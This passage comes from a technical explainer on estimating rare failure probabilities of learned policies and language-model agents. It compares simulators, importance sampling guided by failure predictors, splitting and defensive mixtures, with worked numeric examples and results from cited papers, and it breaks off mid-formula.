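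The number of real runs needed to detect a model's bias grows with the break-even number, because at break-even the standard error of the real test equals the bias. Detecting the bias reliably takes several times more runs than that. To have about an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the real rate is higher than the simulated 0.00005, the team would need about 180,000 real runs. For a model with b = 0.1, it would need nearly six million. With that many real runs, the team could estimate p better from the runs alone than from the model's uncorrected answer.

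The check that the team can feasibly run also detects only overestimates of the failure rate. By the rule of three, 10,000 runs without a failure are evidence against any p above 0.0003, so they could expose a simulator that gives a rate of 0.001. They could not expose one that gives too low a rate, because even a rate of zero is consistent with no failures.

With more real data, more estimates from simulated survey respondents can be judged valid or invalid. *Wrong Together* (2026) compares such estimates with human answers and classes them as valid, invalid or unresolved. The unresolved share fell from 22.3% with an assumed sample of 250 people to 5.4% with 4,000. Of the resolved estimates, 56% to 58% were invalid at every sample size.

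More simulated data can't fill this gap. *Synthetic Data for Portfolios* (2025), a paper on artificial financial returns, shows that statistics computed on generated data approach those of the original sample, no matter how much data the model generates. A small original sample also makes the model hard to evaluate. If a team fits a simulator to 10,000 real runs that contain no failures, any simulated failures come from the simulator's assumptions.

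Checking a model against the data used to fit it can also be misleading. *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (2026) examines programs that generate artificial examples of a rare class. The usual check finds the nearest real example to each artificial one in the sample the generator used, and counts the artificial example as invalid if that neighbour belongs to the common class. Tests against real examples withheld from the generator showed that this check underestimates the invalid share in 96% to 99% of cases. Only more withheld real data strengthens the check, and for a very safe policy that data would have to include failures.

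A simulator is easier to check on policies that fail often, but its accuracy there may mean little for rare failures. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a world model, a learned simulator that predicts future observations from past ones and the policy's actions. Across 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty, the success rates it estimated differed from the reference rates by 7.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.9 for a baseline. That accuracy is useful for ranking policies with moderate success rates, and the ranking agreed well with the reference. But an error of 7.1 percentage points is about 700 times the failure probability in our example.

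The direction of a model's bias may even change from one set of tasks to another. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested a released robot world model that scores how likely each sequence of actions is to succeed. They used 0.5 as the threshold, without assuming that the scores were calibrated probabilities. On one suite of simulated tasks, the model scored 79% of verified failures above 0.5. On another suite, it gave almost everything a low score, including 99.7% of the successes. Correcting for the bias measured on the first suite would have made the estimates on the second suite worse.

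## Can a failure predictor choose the tests without biasing the answer?

A tester can avoid this problem with importance sampling, as in the driving example, where the model only chose the tests and every outcome came from the real policy. A short calculation shows that, with one exception, errors in the model don't bias the estimate. A better predictor saves the tester more runs.

### Reweighting the outcomes

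Let d(x) be the probability of starting condition x in deployment and t(x) its probability in the test. Then t is the proposal distribution, and d(x)/t(x) is the importance weight. The estimate of p is the average over all runs of the outcome, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, multiplied by the run's weight.

To check for bias, consider what one run contributes on average. It starts from x with probability t(x), fails with probability f(x), and then counts as d(x)/t(x). Adding this up over all conditions gives

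Σ t(x) × f(x) × d(x)/t(x) = Σ d(x) × f(x) = p.

The proposal cancels out of the estimate's expected value. The predictor affects only the proposal, so its errors don't bias the estimate, even if it outputs random positive numbers.

The exception is when t(x) is zero for a condition that occurs in deployment and can lead to failure. The test never draws that condition, so the sum leaves out its share of p and the estimate is too low on average. The tester can prevent this by never letting the predicted risk be exactly zero, though a very small t(x) causes other practical problems.

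### How many runs should each start get?

The proposal does affect the variance. Since each outcome is 0 or 1, squaring it changes nothing, and the average squared contribution of a run is

Σ d(x)² × f(x) / t(x).

The variance per run is this sum minus p². Uesato and colleagues prove that the sum is smallest when t(x) is proportional to d(x) × √f(x). Their proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which here says that

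(Σ d(x) × √f(x))² ≤ (Σ d(x)² × f(x) / t(x)) × (Σ t(x)).

The probabilities t(x) add up to 1, so the left-hand side is a lower bound on the sum we want to minimise. The two sides are equal when t(x) is proportional to d(x) × √f(x). For example, if one start is four times as likely to fail as another, its ratio t(x)/d(x) should be twice as large.

In the driving example, 1% of starts are hard and fail with probability 0.009, and the rest fail with probability 0.0000101. The rule gives

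- hard starts: 0.01 × √0.009 = 0.00095
- easy starts: 0.99 × √0.0000101 = 0.00315

The total is about 0.0041, so hard starts should get 0.00095/0.0041, or 23%, of the runs. The variance per run is then 0.0041², or about 0.000017. Plain Monte Carlo has a variance of 0.0001, about six times as high, so the tester reaches a relative standard error of 10% with about 168,000 runs instead of a million. About 350 of those runs should fail from hard starts, each with a weight of 0.043, and one or two from easy starts, each with a weight of 1.29.

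Choosing starts in proportion to the risk itself would save no runs. It would send 90% of the runs to hard starts, because they cause 90% of the failures, but with t(x) = d(x) × f(x)/p, the sum above becomes p × Σ d(x) = p, the same as for plain Monte Carlo. This happens for any policy that has some chance of failing from every start. Failures from easy starts become so rare in the test, and their weights so large, that the extra variance cancels the gain from the hard starts.

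The largest possible reduction in runs depends on how unevenly the risk is spread. The brittle language-model agent always fails on one prompt in a million and never on any other, so √f(x) equals f(x) and the best proposal draws only the failing prompt. Every run then fails with a weight of exactly p, so one run gives the right answer. Renganathan and Booth prove this for any system whose inputs fully determine the outcome. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing p and every failing condition, but it is a useful target for approximate methods.

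The erratic agent is the opposite case, with a one-in-a-million chance of failing whatever the prompt. Since √f(x) is the same for every prompt, the best proposal is the deployment distribution, and even a perfect failure predictor saves no runs. To measure this agent's risk in fewer runs, the tester has to influence the chance events within each run.

### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

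The square-root rule requires f, which the tester doesn't know. Learning f from the finished policy is about as hard as measuring p directly. The simulated humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested failed about once in 110,000 runs, and its training took fewer than 300,000 runs. A test with as many runs as the training would contain two or three failures, far too few to learn which starting poses are dangerous.

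Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained the predictor on data from earlier versions of the same policy. These versions fail much more often, and the tester can record their starting conditions and outcomes during training without doing extra runs. The predictor was a neural network that estimated the probability of failure from the starting condition, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the training procedure had added to the policy's actions. They discarded data from early in training, when failures were very frequent, and kept the last 150,000 runs for the driving agent and the last 200,000 for the humanoid.

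Their test procedure uses the predicted risk, f̂(x), as follows:

1. Draw a start x from the ordinary distribution and compute f̂(x).
2. Keep the start with probability √f̂(x). Otherwise discard it and draw another.
3. Run the policy from that start. If it fails, add 1/√f̂(x) to a running total.
4. After the last run, divide the total by the number of runs and multiply by the average of √f̂ over a large sample of ordinary starts.

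Discarding a start takes one evaluation of the predictor, which is far less work than a run. The remaining starts follow the square-root rule, with f̂ in place of f, and steps 3 and 4 together apply the importance weight. The tester must be able to draw starts from d(x) but doesn't need to know its numerical value.

If the predictor overestimates every risk by the same factor, that factor cancels between steps 3 and 4. Only the relative risks matter, so weaker versions of the agent can be useful. If an earlier version of our driving agent failed 100 times as often from every start (with probability 0.9 from hard starts and 0.00101 from easy ones), the rule would still send 23% of the runs to hard starts.

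Moderate errors in the relative risks don't waste many runs either. For example, later training might have cut the failure rate by a much larger factor from easy starts than from hard ones. If the earlier version failed with probability 0.5 from hard starts and 0.01 from easy ones, a predictor with these values would send only 7% of the runs to hard starts. The tester would still need only about a quarter as many runs as with plain Monte Carlo, compared with a sixth for the ideal split.

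The method assumes that the weaker versions fail in ways related to the finished policy's failures. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the final failures look nothing like the earlier ones. The assumption is plausible for successive versions from one training run, which is the setting they tested. It is less safe if developers change the reward or the training data near the end of training, because the predictor's data would not include failures introduced by that change.

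### How many runs did the predictor save?

Uesato and colleagues tested the method on a simulated racing car, whose starting condition was a track shape described by 12 numbers, and on the humanoid, whose starting condition was a standing pose. The search results are medians over five policies, so the ratios don't match exactly:

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a failure, plain testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
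| Runs to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Runs to estimate p within a factor of three, plain testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs to estimate p within a factor of three, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Reduction | about 14 times | 34 times |

In the "factor of three" rows, the estimate must meet that standard 95% of the time. With 15,000 ordinary runs of the humanoid, a tester would have about a 13% chance of seeing at least one failure.

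To search for failures, they drew 1,000 candidate tracks, or 10,000 candidate poses for the humanoid, and ran the policy only from the one with the highest predicted risk, repeating this until it failed. Drawing 100,000 poses at a time instead of 10,000 cut the median number of runs needed to find a humanoid failure from 33 to 11. Using the predictor reduced the expected time to find a humanoid failure from 77 hours to 6 minutes, or to about 76 minutes including the time spent training the predictor.

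A simpler search reruns the policy from every start that caused a failure during training, most recent first. On the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 runs. One of the five policies no longer failed from any of those starts, although it still failed from others. The learned predictor did better because it could generalise to starts the policy had never encountered in training.

Uesato and colleagues argue that needing fewer runs to estimate risk shows that their method covers the different ways of failing well. If it had neglected an important kind of failure, they reason, its estimates would have varied wildly. We can accept this for these two tasks, because they compared the estimates with reference values from 5 million plain runs of the driving agent and 20 million of the humanoid. A tester who needs the method because plain testing is too slow won't have such reference values.

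The predictor also helped choose between the 50 humanoid versions, most of which plain testing couldn't rank. Guided testing soon made the weaker versions fail and selected one more than three times as robust as the one plain testing selected. Plain testing's choice was still poor after 500,000 runs. Developers often have to decide which version to release, so this result probably matters more to them than an accurate value of p.

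### Using near misses to find failures

If each run has a graded score for how close it came to failure, the tester can start from ordinary runs and move towards failure in stages, without any weaker versions. The cross-entropy method does this by repeatedly refitting the proposal. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, describe the procedure:

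1. Draw a batch of runs from the current proposal and compute their importance weights.
2. Sort the runs by danger, and temporarily treat the most dangerous fraction, say 10%, as failures.
3. Adjust the proposal so that these runs become as likely as possible, counting each in proportion to its weight.
4. Repeat until the temporary threshold reaches the real definition of failure.

If each batch reaches events about ten times rarer than the batch before, a one-in-100,000 failure takes about five batches. The final estimate uses reweighted runs from all the batches. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) used this approach to test whole self-driving systems in simulation.

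The proposal has to come from a family of distributions that the tester picks in advance, such as bell curves, and the family may not fit the failures. Corso and colleagues tested a controller that balances a pendulum while random torques push it. The pendulum falls, to the left or the right, in about 2 of every 100,000 runs. With 50,000 runs, plain Monte Carlo had an average relative error of about 100%. The cross-entropy method reduced this to 52% but consistently underestimated the failure rate, because a single bell curve tends to cover falls to only one side. A mixture of two bell curves reduced the error to 25%.

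Splitting instead uses the score to break p into a product of larger probabilities, such as the chance that a run comes within ten metres of a collision, then the chance that such a run comes within five, and so on. Suppose p is one in 100,000 and we choose five levels, each reached by one in ten of the runs that reached the level before. With n runs per level, each measured fraction has a squared relative error of 9/n, and these five errors add up to roughly 45/n. For a relative standard error of 10%, n has to be 4,500, so the total is 22,500 runs instead of ten million. For p of one in a million, the total rises only to about 32,000.

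This calculation assumes that the tester can easily produce fresh runs at each level. In practice, the tester uses a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which copies the inputs of runs that passed, makes small random changes, and accepts or rejects each change by a rule that preserves the original probabilities. The copies resemble each other at first, so making them independent takes extra simulation, and if the dangerous region has an awkward shape, they may never spread through all of it.

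*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by replacing the hard levels with a gradually stiffer penalty on safe runs, so the sampler can follow the slope of the score towards failure. It also measures the step between successive stages with bridge sampling, which combines samples from both stages and works best when the two overlap. A neural network reshapes the stages to increase the overlap.

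They gave every method the same number of simulator calls, between 50,000 and 100,000 depending on the task. The errors below are square roots of the relative mean squared errors that they report:

| Task | Failure probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a rocket in gusty wind | 0.000023 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 0.000016 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
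| Car racing, first learned policy | about 0.000025 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Car racing, second learned policy | about 0.0000095 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

On the hill task, splitting did worse than plain testing because the failures lay in a very irregular region. The errors reported for the racing task include only the variance, because even two million plain runs did not give an exact reference. The two racing policies had almost the same average reward, 903 and 899, but one failed about two and a half times as often as the other. Neural bridge sampling could distinguish the two policies at the most extreme failures, which plain testing could not do with the same budget.

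The hill task also shows how much a failure probability depends on the distribution of conditions. Earlier researchers had proved that the controller succeeds from every starting position in a given range if the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues added a small random starting speed, and the controller then failed about 16 times in a million.

These methods are only worth using for rare failures. In a synthetic test by Sinha and colleagues, plain Monte Carlo was more efficient when the failure probability p was above about one in a thousand, because moving through the stages has a fixed overhead. The methods' accuracy guarantee is also weaker than the one for importance sampling with a fixed proposal. It holds only when the number of samples is large and the Markov chains have fully mixed, so estimates from short runs can be biased.

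### Steering chance within a run

The methods so far treat all the inputs to a run as a single list, which becomes very long when the run has many random events. A simulated F-16 with six random sensor errors at each of 200 time steps has 1,200 inputs, and fitting a good proposal to so many at once is very hard. The alternative is to learn a rule that sets the probabilities of the next random event from the current state, such as the aircraft's height, speed and angle, and to apply that rule at every step.

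The importance weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. Each step's weight is the true probability of the event divided by its probability under the rule. The physics of the aircraft and the behaviour of the policy are the same under both, so they cancel, and the tester doesn't need formulas for them.

The best rule follows from a failure predictor that works at every moment of the run. Let V(s) be the probability that a run now in state s will end in failure, and suppose that the tester controls all the randomness. Corso and colleagues explain that the best rule multiplies the true probability of each event by V(next state)/V(current state). If a gust would double the chance of a crash, the rule makes that gust twice as likely. The weight of the step is then V(current state)/V(next state), and when we multiply these along a run, everything between the first and last states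 cancels:

V(s₀)/V(s₁) × V(s₁)/V(s₂) × … × V(s₍T−1₎)/V(s_T) = V(s₀)/V(s_T).

Under the best rule, every run ends in failure, where V(s_T) is 1, so every run has weight V(s₀). For a fixed start, this weight equals p. The square root is no longer needed because nothing is left random once the tester has chosen every event.

With a learned approximation of V, the weights no longer cancel exactly, and their errors multiply over a long run. If the weight of each step varies independently by 10%, the product over 200 steps has a relative standard deviation of about 250%. This growth in error is the main difficulty for long runs, including those of language-model agents.

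Corso and colleagues learned the rule by reinforcement learning, treating the source of random events as an opponent that tries to make the controller fail. Their best version raised the probability of events that had led to failures or near failures. On the pendulum with torques from a continuous range, this version had an average error of 51% with a single rule, which found falls to only one side. Using two rules, which specialised in different sides, reduced the average error to 10%. The method failed in early experiments with many random inputs per step.

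*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* introduces a more stable way to fit the rule, called SPAIS. It maintains a set of sample runs that gradually comes to resemble real failures. In each round it draws new runs from the current rule, replaces old runs with new ones according to the ratio of their weights, and refits the rule to the set. Runs that almost fail get partial credit, which helps before the rule has produced any failures. The table gives average relative errors over ten trials of 50,000 runs:

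| System | Failure probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | Corso and colleagues' method | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.000020 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 0.000059 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 0.000022 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 0.000066 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

The 47% for the pendulum is close to what Corso and colleagues found with a single rule, so their method might have compared better with two rules. SPAIS was still the most accurate on all four systems, and the rules it learned could help engineers fix the controllers. For the F-16, SPAIS increased the error in the measured roll angle just before the controller would have pulled up, which delayed the manoeuvre. But most of these controllers follow hand-written rules, so the results are only indirect evidence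 about learned policies.

In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) use a related method that changes the probabilities after every step, without waiting for the run to end. It updates an estimate of V as the simulation proceeds and uses it to make dangerous events more likely. They tested a learned agent that crosses a small grid while the environment controls a patch of lava. The agent fails in about four runs in a thousand. Their estimate settled after 552 runs, compared with 19,306 for plain Monte Carlo, and the two estimates agreed to within about 2%. Because their runs were longer, the number of simulation steps fell by a smaller factor of about nine, from 78,300 to 8,884.

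### Fitting a surrogate as the tests proceed

When each run is very slow, the tester may have time for only a few hundred. The usual approach is to use some of them to fit a surrogate, a fast approximation of the danger score, and the rest for importance sampling guided by the surrogate. Renganathan and Booth point out that this wastes runs, since most of those used for fitting are far from any failure and don't contribute to the estimate. Their method uses every run for both fitting and estimation.

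Their surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a predicted score and its uncertainty at each point. They use these to compute the probability that an input leads to failure. The proposal favours inputs where this probability is high, but also draws a shrinking share of runs from the ordinary distribution, so that they keep testing inputs the surrogate predicts are safe. After each batch, they refit the surrogate and the proposal, then reweight all the runs using the average of all the proposals they have drawn from.

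In one example, a steel shaft fails under bending and twisting with a probability of about 4.7 in a million, and the estimate was close to this after fewer than 100 simulations. Only about one in 2,000 plain tests of 100 simulations would contain a failure. However, the estimate also used the surrogate's own estimate, corrected with the real outcomes. On a synthetic test with several separate failure regions, the version that used only reweighting consistently underestimated the failure probability.

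We don't yet know whether this works for learned policies. The examples are formulas with two to five inputs, while a driving scene or a prompt has far more inputs. Renganathan and Booth say their method scales poorly with the number of inputs and doesn't directly handle discrete ones. Gao and Karniadakis (2026), in *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation*, extend the idea to 100 inputs by using a neural network as the surrogate. They improve the network only in the region covered by the current proposal, choosing new simulations that are close to the predicted failure boundary but different from one another. They report about the same accuracy as adaptive importance sampling without a surrogate, with far fewer slow simulations, but their test problems are physical equations and synthetic functions.

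### What does the tester need to control?

The methods make different demands on the tester:

| Method | Graded score | Control over the run | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor from weaker versions | Not needed, but requires records of those versions | Starting condition | A way to draw ordinary starts |
| Cross-entropy search | Needed | Every input that the proposal changes | A formula for those inputs |
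| Splitting and bridge sampling | Needed, with its slope or a surrogate for the neural version | Every input, so that altered copies can run | A formula for all inputs |
| SPAIS and Corso and colleagues' method | Needed | Random events at every step | The probability of each event in each state |
| Xu and colleagues' method | Not needed in the grid test | Random events at every step | The probability of each event in each state |
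| Surrogate-guided sampling | Needed | A modest number of continuous inputs | A formula for those inputs |

Only the predictor from weaker versions could easily work with a physical robot, because a tester can choose the robot's starting position but not the next gust of wind. The other methods usually need a simulator that can restart thousands of times, so their estimates include the simulator's bias. Sinha and colleagues assume that the distribution of conditions is known, and warn that this could lead to overconfidence if the real distribution differs.

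Language models are unusual because a tester with access to the model's token probabilities knows the true probabilities within a run and can change them without a simulator. Yang and colleagues do this by altering the target model's parameters and using the altered copy as the proposal.

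## Why can an unbiased estimate still report too little risk?

Reweighting keeps the estimate unbiased whether the proposal comes from a failure predictor or from an altered language model. But "unbiased" describes the average over many test campaigns, and a company usually runs only one before a release. If the proposal samples some kind of failure too rarely, most campaigns will underestimate the risk and a few will greatly overestimate it.

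### What one campaign reports

The driving agent from the earlier example has p = 0.0001, and the 1% of starts that are hard cause 90% of its failures. If the tester trusts the failure predictor too much and sends 99% of 100,000 runs to hard starts, each hard start has a weight of 0.01/0.99 ≈ 0.0101, and each easy start has a weight of 0.99/0.01 = 99.

The 99,000 runs from hard starts produce about 891 failures, which contribute 891 × 0.0101/100,000 = 0.00009 to the estimate. The 1,000 runs from easy starts have only about a 1% chance of producing any failure. So in 99 campaigns out of 100 the estimate is near 0.00009, with a 95% interval of about 0.000084 to 0.000096, which excludes the true value. In the remaining campaign, a single easy failure adds 99/100,000 = 0.00099, and the estimate jumps to nearly 11 times the truth. The average is still correct:

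0.99 × 0.00009 + 0.01 × 0.00108 = 0.0001.

The variance per run is about 0.00099, ten times that of plain Monte Carlo. The campaign's true standard error is therefore about 100% of p, but the standard error computed from a typical campaign's data is about 3%. The nominal 95% interval contains p in only about one campaign in ten. Moderately larger campaigns are even more misleading, because with a million runs the interval narrows to about 0.000088 to 0.000092, while 90% of campaigns still contain no failure from an easy start.

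An underestimate of 10% would rarely matter, but the data would usually look the same if the missing share were much larger. If easy starts failed ten times as often, p would be 0.00019, and 90 campaigns in 100 would still give an estimate of about 0.00009. The tester can get a valid upper limit by treating the two groups separately. By the rule of three, 1,000 runs from easy starts without a failure show only that such starts fail less than 0.3% of the time, so p could be as high as 0.0031, about 34 times the reported estimate.

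### How much risk can a proposal hide?

A proposal can also miss most of the risk. Suppose random gusts push a car sideways by an amount X, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The car leaves the road if X is above 4, which has a probability of 0.000032, or below −3, which has a probability of 0.00135. If the tester's search finds only the failures above 4, a natural proposal is a bell curve centred on 4 with the same standard deviation, and each run then has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of a gust below −3. A million runs will give a stable estimate of 0.000032, which is 44 times too low.

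*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this. As failures become rarer, the true relative error grows exponentially, but the estimate settles on the probability of the side that the proposal covers, and the error computed from the data does not reveal this growth. In one experiment with two separate failure regions, the cross-entropy method covered only one. Its estimates were 50% too low, yet the reported relative error was below 1% in some settings. A follow-up paper, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021), warns that a user could make a big mistake this way without knowing it.

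Aiming the proposal at the right region isn't always enough either. For normally distributed inputs and a single convex failure region, *Rare-Event Simulation Without Structural Information* (Huang, Lam and Zhao, 2018) gives an upper limit on the average squared contribution of a run, which determines the variance. This limit grows by a factor of exp(d²) when the proposal's centre is d standard deviations from the most likely failure. The factor is 2.7 for d = 1 and 55 for d = 2. With 100 inputs, an error of only 0.2 standard deviations in each makes d equal to 2.

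When the tester steers chance events within a run, small errors in the learned rule can also hide a failure, because they multiply from step to step. Suppose the rule makes each event leading to some failure slightly too rare, so that the event's true probability is 1.05 times its probability under the rule. After 100 steps, the run's weight is 1.05^100, or about 130, so the failure is about 130 times rarer in the test than in deployment. If it happens once in 100,000 deployed runs, it will appear about once in 13 million test runs. After 1,000 steps, the weight would be about 10^21.

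Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, argue that researchers worry too much about missed regions. A missed region can raise the variance enormously because of an event so unlikely that no realistic test would include it. Our example partly supports them. The estimator's variance is ten times that of plain Monte Carlo, yet with 100,000 runs both methods land within a factor of three of the truth about 99% of the time. Bai, Huang and colleagues also prove that, for a broad class of problems, covering only the most likely failure region is enough as failures become rarer, provided that the number of runs doesn't grow too fast.

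The argument depends on the missed regions being minor, which a tester can't check without knowing where they are. In the gust example, the missed side holds 98% of the risk. Bai and colleagues themselves warn of underestimation. They say covering every region is safer where possible, and that testers need diagnostics for when the condition fails.

### Why the usual checks miss it

The most common check is the standard error computed from the weighted outcomes. It includes only failures the test has drawn, so any heavily weighted failures missing from the estimate are also missing from the standard error.

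Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, demonstrate this with 100 coin flips. They draw flips from a fair coin and reweight them to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The quantity to estimate is the total probability, which is 1. The biased coin gives 70 or more heads about 55% of the time, but the fair coin does so only about four times in 100,000. A test of 1,000 sequences will therefore usually contain no such sequence, and the estimates from those tests will average about 0.45. In their simulations of up to a million sequences, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small and was a misleading measure of the actual error. They also prove that for any tolerance there is a number of runs by which the estimated standard deviation will probably fall below it, however badly the proposal fits. That number is astronomically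 large, so the theorem is a warning in principle, but the coin example shows that the problem also arises in tests of ordinary size.

Another check is the effective sample size, usually computed as (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of a run. It equals the number of runs when all the weights are equal and falls when a few of them dominate. In our example, it is 891 out of 891 for the failures alone, because every observed failure has the same weight, but about 1,020 for all 100,000 runs. The second figure looks alarming, but it measures how far the proposal is from the deployment distribution. Plain Monte Carlo therefore always gets a perfect score when all runs are included, even where a good proposal would need a sixth as many runs.

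Even that version can miss the problem completely. In a case adapted from Chatterjee and Diaconis, a test draws from a million conditions with equal probability, but one of them accounts for half of deployment. With 10,000 runs, the test has a 99% chance of never drawing that condition. If it never does, every run has a weight of one half, so the effective sample size is the full 10,000. The problem is still visible in the average weight, which is 0.5 when it should be about 1. With rare failures, the average weight barely changes. If the test misses a region with a deployment probability of 0.00001, the average falls from 1 to 0.99999, which is too small a change to notice.

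Chatterjee and Diaconis propose a different check, the largest weight's expected share of the total weight, and suggest 0.01 as a possible threshold. They designed it for ordinary averages and say that it can fail. In the driving example this share is about 0.001 whether we include all the runs or only the failures, so the test that sends 99% of its runs to hard starts would pass this check.

Whether the estimate succeeds depends on failures that the test may never have drawn. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) prove in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that the relative error vanishes if and only if the weight of a failure drawn from deployment becomes negligible compared with np. The theorem concerns a limit, but we can use it as a rough check. With n = 100,000 runs and p = 0.0001, np is 10. Nine in ten deployment failures come from hard starts and have a weight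 of 0.01, which is small enough, but the rest have a weight of 99, which is far too large.

A tester can partly apply this condition by collecting failures from elsewhere, such as incident reports or earlier versions of the policy, and computing the weight each would have under the proposal. A weight above n times the estimated p means that the proposal samples that kind of failure too rarely. This check only works for kinds of failure that somebody has already seen.

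Repeating the campaign isn't a reliable check either, because in our example, 99 campaigns out of 100 give nearly identical estimates. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that a small test will often underestimate the risk if the predictor underrates some starts. They say this danger is smaller because a predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates risk, and because the network they used for the humanoid predicts higher risks for poses unlike those in its training data.

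### Mixing in ordinary runs

A cheap safeguard is to draw some of the runs from the deployment distribution. If a share α of the runs comes from the guided proposal g and the rest from the deployment distribution d, the weight of any run is

d / (αg + (1 − α)d) ≤ 1/(1 − α).

With α = 0.5, no weight can exceed 2. Statisticians call this a defensive mixture, an idea that goes back to Hesterberg and that Owen and Zhou developed further. Without it, the weights may have no upper limit, and Owen (2018) warns in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can have infinite variance.

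The cap on the weights also limits the variance per run to at most p/(1 − α), so with α = 0.5 the tester never needs more than about twice as many runs as with plain Monte Carlo. This holds for any policy, learned or not, and any predictor. In our example, mixing the guided proposal half and half with ordinary runs sends 50% of all the runs to hard starts, which is the even split we considered earlier. For 100,000 runs, the three designs compare as follows:

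| Design | Largest weight | True relative standard error | Error a typical campaign reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided, 99% to hard starts | 99 | 100% | 3% |
| Half guided, half ordinary | 1.98 | 15% | 5% |
| Plain Monte Carlo | 1 | 32% | 32% |

The mixture is the most accurate of the three, but its reported error is still too small. About 60% of its campaigns contain no failure from an easy start, and the intervals from those campaigns usually exclude the true value. Bounded weights limit how wrong the estimate can be, but they don't make the usual interval valid.

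The method of Uesato and colleagues needs no new information to use such a mixture. The weight becomes 1/(α√f̂(x)/S + 1 − α), where f̂ is the predicted risk and S is the average of √f̂ over ordinary starts. But if testers steer events within a run, they have to apply the mixture to whole runs. If they instead chose between the guided rule and the true probabilities with equal probability at each of 100 steps, the cap on the weight would be 2 per step, or 2^100 for the run.

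Uesato and colleagues instead suggest running a plain test and a guided test side by side. If the plain test finds "at least several failures", the tester uses its estimate, and otherwise uses the guided one. Together, the two tests never need more than twice as many runs as plain testing alone. This guarantee also requires no assumption about the policy, but it applies only where plain testing would have worked. For a very safe policy, the plain test finds nothing and the tester has to rely on the guided estimate, which may miss a whole class of failures.

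The switching rule also introduces a bias, because the tester keeps the plain estimate only when it is fairly high. If the driving agent gets 50,000 runs of each kind and "several" means at least five, the combined estimate averages about 0.000117 instead of 0.0001. This error is in the safe direction because it overstates the risk. A defensive mixture has the same cap of two without the bias, so it is usually the better choice.

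### Can a learned failure set give a safe upper limit?

Arief and colleagues aim for an estimate that is too high rather than an unbiased one. Their method, Deep-PrAE, learns a set of conditions and estimates the probability of that set. The set may include many safe conditions, but it must have no false negatives, meaning that it must include every condition in which the system fails.

A classifier trained on a finite sample can't normally promise this. They get the promise from an assumption that they call orthogonal monotonicity, which says that if a condition causes a failure, any condition at least as extreme in every input does too. It follows that if a run is safe, every milder condition is safe. For example, if the car survives braking of strength 3 on a road with slipperiness 2, it will survive anything with braking up to 3 and slipperiness up to 2. The procedure has four steps:

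1. Run the system on conditions spread across the whole space.
2. Around each safe run, mark the box of conditions that are milder in every input.
3. Train a neural network to separate failures from safe runs, then lower its threshold until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the marked boxes.
4. Estimate the probability of everything else by importance sampling, with a separate bell curve for each part of the set.

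The last step uses the learned set instead of running the system, so the model's error becomes bias again, as with a simulator. Under the assumption, however, this bias can only be upward. The neural network also gives the set a smoother boundary than the boxes do, so it needs fewer bell curves. In a driving test with 15 random inputs, the boxes alone needed 5,644 bell curves and the network's set needed 42.

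For that test, Arief and colleagues say that checking whether the crash rate is below one in 100 million would take about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain Monte Carlo. Their relative error of about 1% measures the precision of their upper limit, which may be far above the true crash rate. The car followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a hand-written rule for keeping a safe distance, so the experiment isn't evidence about a learned policy.

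Monotonicity is plausible for a rule like that, since harder braking by the car in front generally leaves less room, but there is little reason to expect it of a learned policy. A driving agent might stop in thick fog, which it saw in training, but misjudge distances in thin fog, which it didn't see. For prompts, it isn't even clear what "more extreme in every input" would mean.

Chance within a run is another obstacle, because the method treats one safe run as proof that a condition is safe. Our driving agent survives a hard start 99.1% of the time, so after a single run the method would usually count a dangerous start, and every milder one, as safe. The tester could make every random event an input, but there would then be very many inputs. The guarantee on how tight the limit is includes a term that shrinks only as the number of runs to the power −1/d, where d is the number of inputs.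 With 15 inputs, halving that term takes roughly 33,000 times as many runs.

### Certifying a set of starting conditions

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, need no such assumption about the shape of the failures. They start with a set of starting conditions that a simplified model of the system predicts to be safe, and use a more detailed simulator to put an upper limit on the probability of failure within the set. A Gaussian process first learns where the failures seem to lie. They then combine runs from that region with ordinary runs in a defensive mixture. With probability at least 1 − β, the true failure probability is below

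Z + sqrt(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β)W / (3(N − 1)),

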